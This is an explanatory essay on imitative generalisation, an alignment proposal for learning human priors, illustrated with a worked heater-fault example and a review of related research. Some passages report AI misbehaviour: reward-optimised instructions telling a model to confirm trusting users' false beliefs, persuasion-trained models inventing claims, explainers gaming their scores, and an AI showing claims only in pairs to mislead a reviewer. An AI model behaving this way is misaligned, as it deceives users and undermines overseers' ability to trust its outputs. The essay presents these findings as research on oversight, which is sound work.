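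Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, introduced this idea in 2020 as *learning the prior*. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version. An AI searches for a text, called z, that describes what can be learned from the data. People judge how plausible z is and what it implies about individual cases, and other models learn to imitate these judgments on a much larger scale.

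### The objective

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well. People who know what dogs are but don't know the breeds would find the second rule far more plausible. The method chooses between such rules using people's *priors*, the probabilities they give to claims before seeing the data.

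The AI looks for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z).

- x is what someone knows about a case in advance, such as a heater's production batch.
- y is the outcome, such as whether the cord overheated.
- P_H(z) is the probability that a person gives z before seeing the data.
- P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who knows x, and assumes z is true, gives the actual outcome.
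- Σ means that the second term is added up over all the records.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The winning text is the one a person would find most probable if they could study every record and reasoned consistently.

In practice, people judge only a sample of texts and records, one record at a time, and a model learns to imitate their answers and scores the rest. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible, since few could assign a probability to either. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, so that the model is always scoring texts similar to ones people have judged. When the search ends, people use the winning z to predict new cases, and another model learns to imitate those predictions. Comparing its answers with people's on a random sample would reveal frequent errors, but would probably miss a serious error that occurred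 once in a million answers.

### One bad batch or a list of exceptions

Suppose technicians open 1,000 returned heaters. They find overheated cords in 60 of the 100 heaters from batch 17 and in 18 of the 900 from other batches. The AI considers three explanations:

- *No difference*: 7.8% of cords overheat, whatever the batch.
- *Bad batch*: 60% of cords overheat in batch 17 and 2% elsewhere.
- *Bad batch with exceptions*: the same, plus three exceptions, such as "half the heaters bought in Leeds on a Tuesday overheat". The exceptions cover four heaters from other batches, three of which overheated.

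The company's engineers give the first explanation a 1 in 2 chance of being true before they see the data, and the second a 1 in 100 chance. They also give each exception a 1 in 100 chance, so the third explanation has a chance of 1 in 100 million. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Explanation | Plausibility, log P_H(z) | Fit, Σ log P_H(y given x, z) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | −0.7 | −273.9 | −274.6 |
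| Bad batch | −4.6 | −155.5 | −160.1 |
| Bad batch with exceptions | −18.4 | −146.6 | −165.0 |

The exceptions improve the fit by 9.0 but reduce plausibility by 13.8. This difference of 4.8 makes the simpler explanation about 125 times as probable as the longer one.

If the technicians opened ten times as many heaters and found the same proportions, including the exceptions would improve the fit by about 90, while the penalty for the added length would still be only 13.8, so the longer explanation would score better. This is reasonable, because a coincidence among four heaters is unlikely to hold across forty.

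### How this differs from an ordinary summary

This objective scores a summary, z, by how well a reader who has only z can predict what the records contain, so leaving out something common lowers the score. People usually judge a summary by comparing it with its source instead.

Suppose z names the cord as the cause and doesn't mention extension leads. A reader might then give an extension lead only a 1% chance of being the recorded cause in each of the 900 heat-damage records. Adding "about a third of these records give an extension lead as the cause" would raise the fit by about 815, far more than any plausible penalty for adding the sentence. Layered summaries can lose 300 scattered mentions, but here the small losses in fit from each mention add up. The test is much weaker for a single decisive record. Leaving out the one note about a heater that caught fire again after a technician replaced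 its cord would lower the score by only a few points.

A stricter test uses records that were not used to write z, since a text can fit its own data by coincidence. Before the AI starts work, ordinary software could set aside 10,000 heater records at random. Once z is written, some engineers would read it and predict the recorded cause in a few hundred of these records, with the diagnosis hidden. Other engineers would make the same predictions without z. If the first group did no better, z would have added little to what they already knew.

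This procedure also avoids some of the doubt about citations, which may have played no part in an AI's conclusion. People make the predictions from z, or a model imitates people who did, so the predictions depend on z as long as the imitation is accurate. However, the test measures only how well z predicts what technicians wrote. If technicians often mistook a faulty thermostat for a faulty cord, a text that repeated their mistake would score well.

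### What researchers have tested

Several studies have tested parts of the proposal, but few bear on it directly, and none appears to have tested all of it. Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" in 2021, and in 2026 a commenter on a related experiment still knew of no empirical work on it.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) applies a similar objective to small puzzles about numbers and sets. A language model proposes rules in words, and the system weighs each rule by its prior plausibility and its fit to the examples. Estimating the prior from people's judgments made the system's answers more like people's and more accurate on average.

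*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one AI could pass on what it had learned to another. A "scientist" model ran ten experiments in a simulated world and wrote an explanation of limited length. A "novice" model, which saw only the explanation, then made predictions about that world. The novices did worse than the scientists, so the explanations had lost some of what the experiments taught. The explanations were useful for predicting how dugongs (sea mammals) grow, but much less useful for predicting people's moral judgments. The models are now old, and newer ones may explain better. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), using the same benchmark, found that scores on this explanation test varied greatly, so the manufacturer shouldn't rely on a handful of predictions.

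The research organisation Transluce has automated this kind of test to explain neurons, the small units that make up a neural network:

1. One model writes descriptions of the inputs that make a neuron fire.
2. A second model reads a description and predicts when the neuron will fire.
3. Software compares the predictions with the neuron's actual activity and scores the description.

The researchers used high-scoring descriptions to train a specialised explainer with only 8 billion parameters, which outperformed GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. The descriptions also helped them investigate why many models treat 9.11 as larger than 9.8. An explainer could raise its score by writing descriptions that suit the predicting model rather than people, and the researchers think this probably happens to some extent. But when they checked some descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones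 seemed better.

Transluce wants to build *oversight assistants*, specialised AI systems that help people supervise other ones. One of its tools, Docent, reads logs of AI agents' work and helps a person turn a vague worry into a precise question. A single collection of logs can contain 400 million tokens, about four times as many as the heater records contain. Transluce proposes to judge such assistants by whether people can answer probing questions correctly after using them. The neuron results are encouraging, but they don't show that people would pass such a test. They also come from a task where software can measure the right answer.

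Two studies measured people's predictions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an AI agent's behaviour and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's new method, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as in three comparison conditions, one of which gave no explanation.

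In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave people hypotheses that an AI had drawn from data and research papers. The project's website (ChicagoHAI's *hypogenic demo*) reports that people's accuracy in recognising AI-generated text rose from 58.9% to 73.1%, and in detecting deception from 57.1% to 64.6%. All the participants rated the hypotheses as helpful, yet they still got more than a third of the deception cases wrong. The head of product safety should therefore measure whether z improves people's predictions, rather than ask whether they found it useful.

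### Lessons stored as text

The experiment that prompted the 2026 comment is probably the one most similar to imitative generalisation. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) improved a model's performance by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its internal weights. In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. The resulting instructions told the model to check whether a user tended to follow advice without question and, if so, to confirm that user's suspicions. Anyone who read the instructions could see what the model had learned and delete the offending lines.

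When the researchers had a model remove such lines, the bad behaviour generally declined and the useful instructions survived. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training. Some of what a model learns may be hard to put into words. The instructions could also omit bad habits the model already had. Similarly, z might omit a mistaken belief about cords if the model that predicts from z already holds that belief.

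### When z is too long to judge

A text that captured everything an AI had learned from a million records might be far too long to read. Christiano came to expect that this text, z, would be about as large as the neural network it was meant to replace. One proposed remedy is for two AIs to debate what z implies for a particular heater, quoting only the relevant passages. But this helps only with predictions, and someone must still judge whether z as a whole is plausible.

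*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, 2022) explains why that is hard. If a claim is 90% likely, four rewordings of it are still about 90% likely to all be true, but two independent claims that are each 90% likely have only an 81% chance of both being true. If z contained 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 23,000. People therefore need to know how the claims in z depend on one another.

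Checking the claims only in pairs can miss a contradiction among all of them. Suppose one of four suppliers, A, B, C or D, made the faulty part, and each is equally likely to have done so. Consider the claims "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C". Any two of them have a 1 in 4 chance of both being true, but all three can't be true together. If the third claim is "A" instead, each pair still has a 1 in 4 chance, and so do all three together. An AI that showed a reviewer the claims only in pairs could make the impossible set look as plausible as the possible one.

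Irving hopes that checking small groups of claims might still be good enough if researchers understood when it fails and left a safety margin. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah suggests checking larger groups as AI systems become more capable, and Evan Hubinger proposes letting a debater point out that its opponent would give a contradictory answer to a different question. For example, the heater AI might treat technicians' diagnoses as reliable when they blame the cord and unreliable when they blame an extension lead, and the reviewer might notice this only by seeing both answers together.

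Long texts are also hard to search for, because an AI can't improve words through the small numerical steps used to train a neural network. Barnes suggests having people propose and revise explanations, then training a model to imitate how they explore. She worries more that words may express some knowledge poorly, such as how proteins fold. The thousand faint clues about the heater could present the same problem.

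Alternatively, z could be a neural network with written labels on its parts. A person could run the network without understanding every calculation and still object if a "husky detector" depended mostly on a "snow detector". The labels would have to be accurate, and nobody yet knows what labels would let people understand everything a large network has learned. Without such labels, the best-scoring z might be "trust this neural network", as Barnes points out in the interview. People should find that implausible, but they also need a better explanation to choose instead.

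### Persuasive wording and hidden signals

Because z scores higher when people find it plausible, the search could favour persuasive writing. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, and the model sometimes made things up. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded people reduced the problem.

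The fit term partly protects imitative generalisation from persuasive falsehoods, since a falsehood about the records will usually lead to bad predictions, but it offers no protection when the records don't bear on a claim. For example, the claim "customers ignore warning labels" could make the case for a recall more convincing without affecting any prediction about cords.

z could also carry signals that a model picks up and a person doesn't. In Biddulph and colleagues' experiment, deleting the main description of a bad strategy sometimes left behind phrases that indirectly encouraged it. In principle, the predicting model should ignore such signals because its task is to imitate a person, but it may not imitate perfectly. The manufacturer could have someone rewrite z in different words and repeat the predictions. If the model did much worse while people did about as well, it had probably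 relied on something in the wording that people didn't see.

### When people's sense of plausibility is wrong

People are often bad at judging the plausibility of even simple claims. Barnes replies that they can use AI assistance to improve their judgments, and can adopt a different prior if they conclude it is better than their own. Strong evidence also makes a poor prior matter less. In the example with 1,000 heaters, "bad batch" would still be more probable than "no difference" even if the engineers had given "bad batch" a prior probability of only 1 in 10⁵⁰.

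More records of the same kind can't correct a bad prior when two explanations predict the same thing. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) explores how several explanations of a model's behaviour can each be useful for predicting it. Suppose the company had sold every heater from batch 17 in one damp region, and had sold no other heaters there. "The batch is faulty" and "damp air damages the cords" would then fit the records equally well, so the engineers would choose between them based on their prior. If they wrongly chose the first, the company might recall only batch 17 and later sell other heaters in damp places, where they would fail. If the engineers wrote down both explanations, they could see where the predictions differ and test them by running a few heaters from another batch in a damp room.
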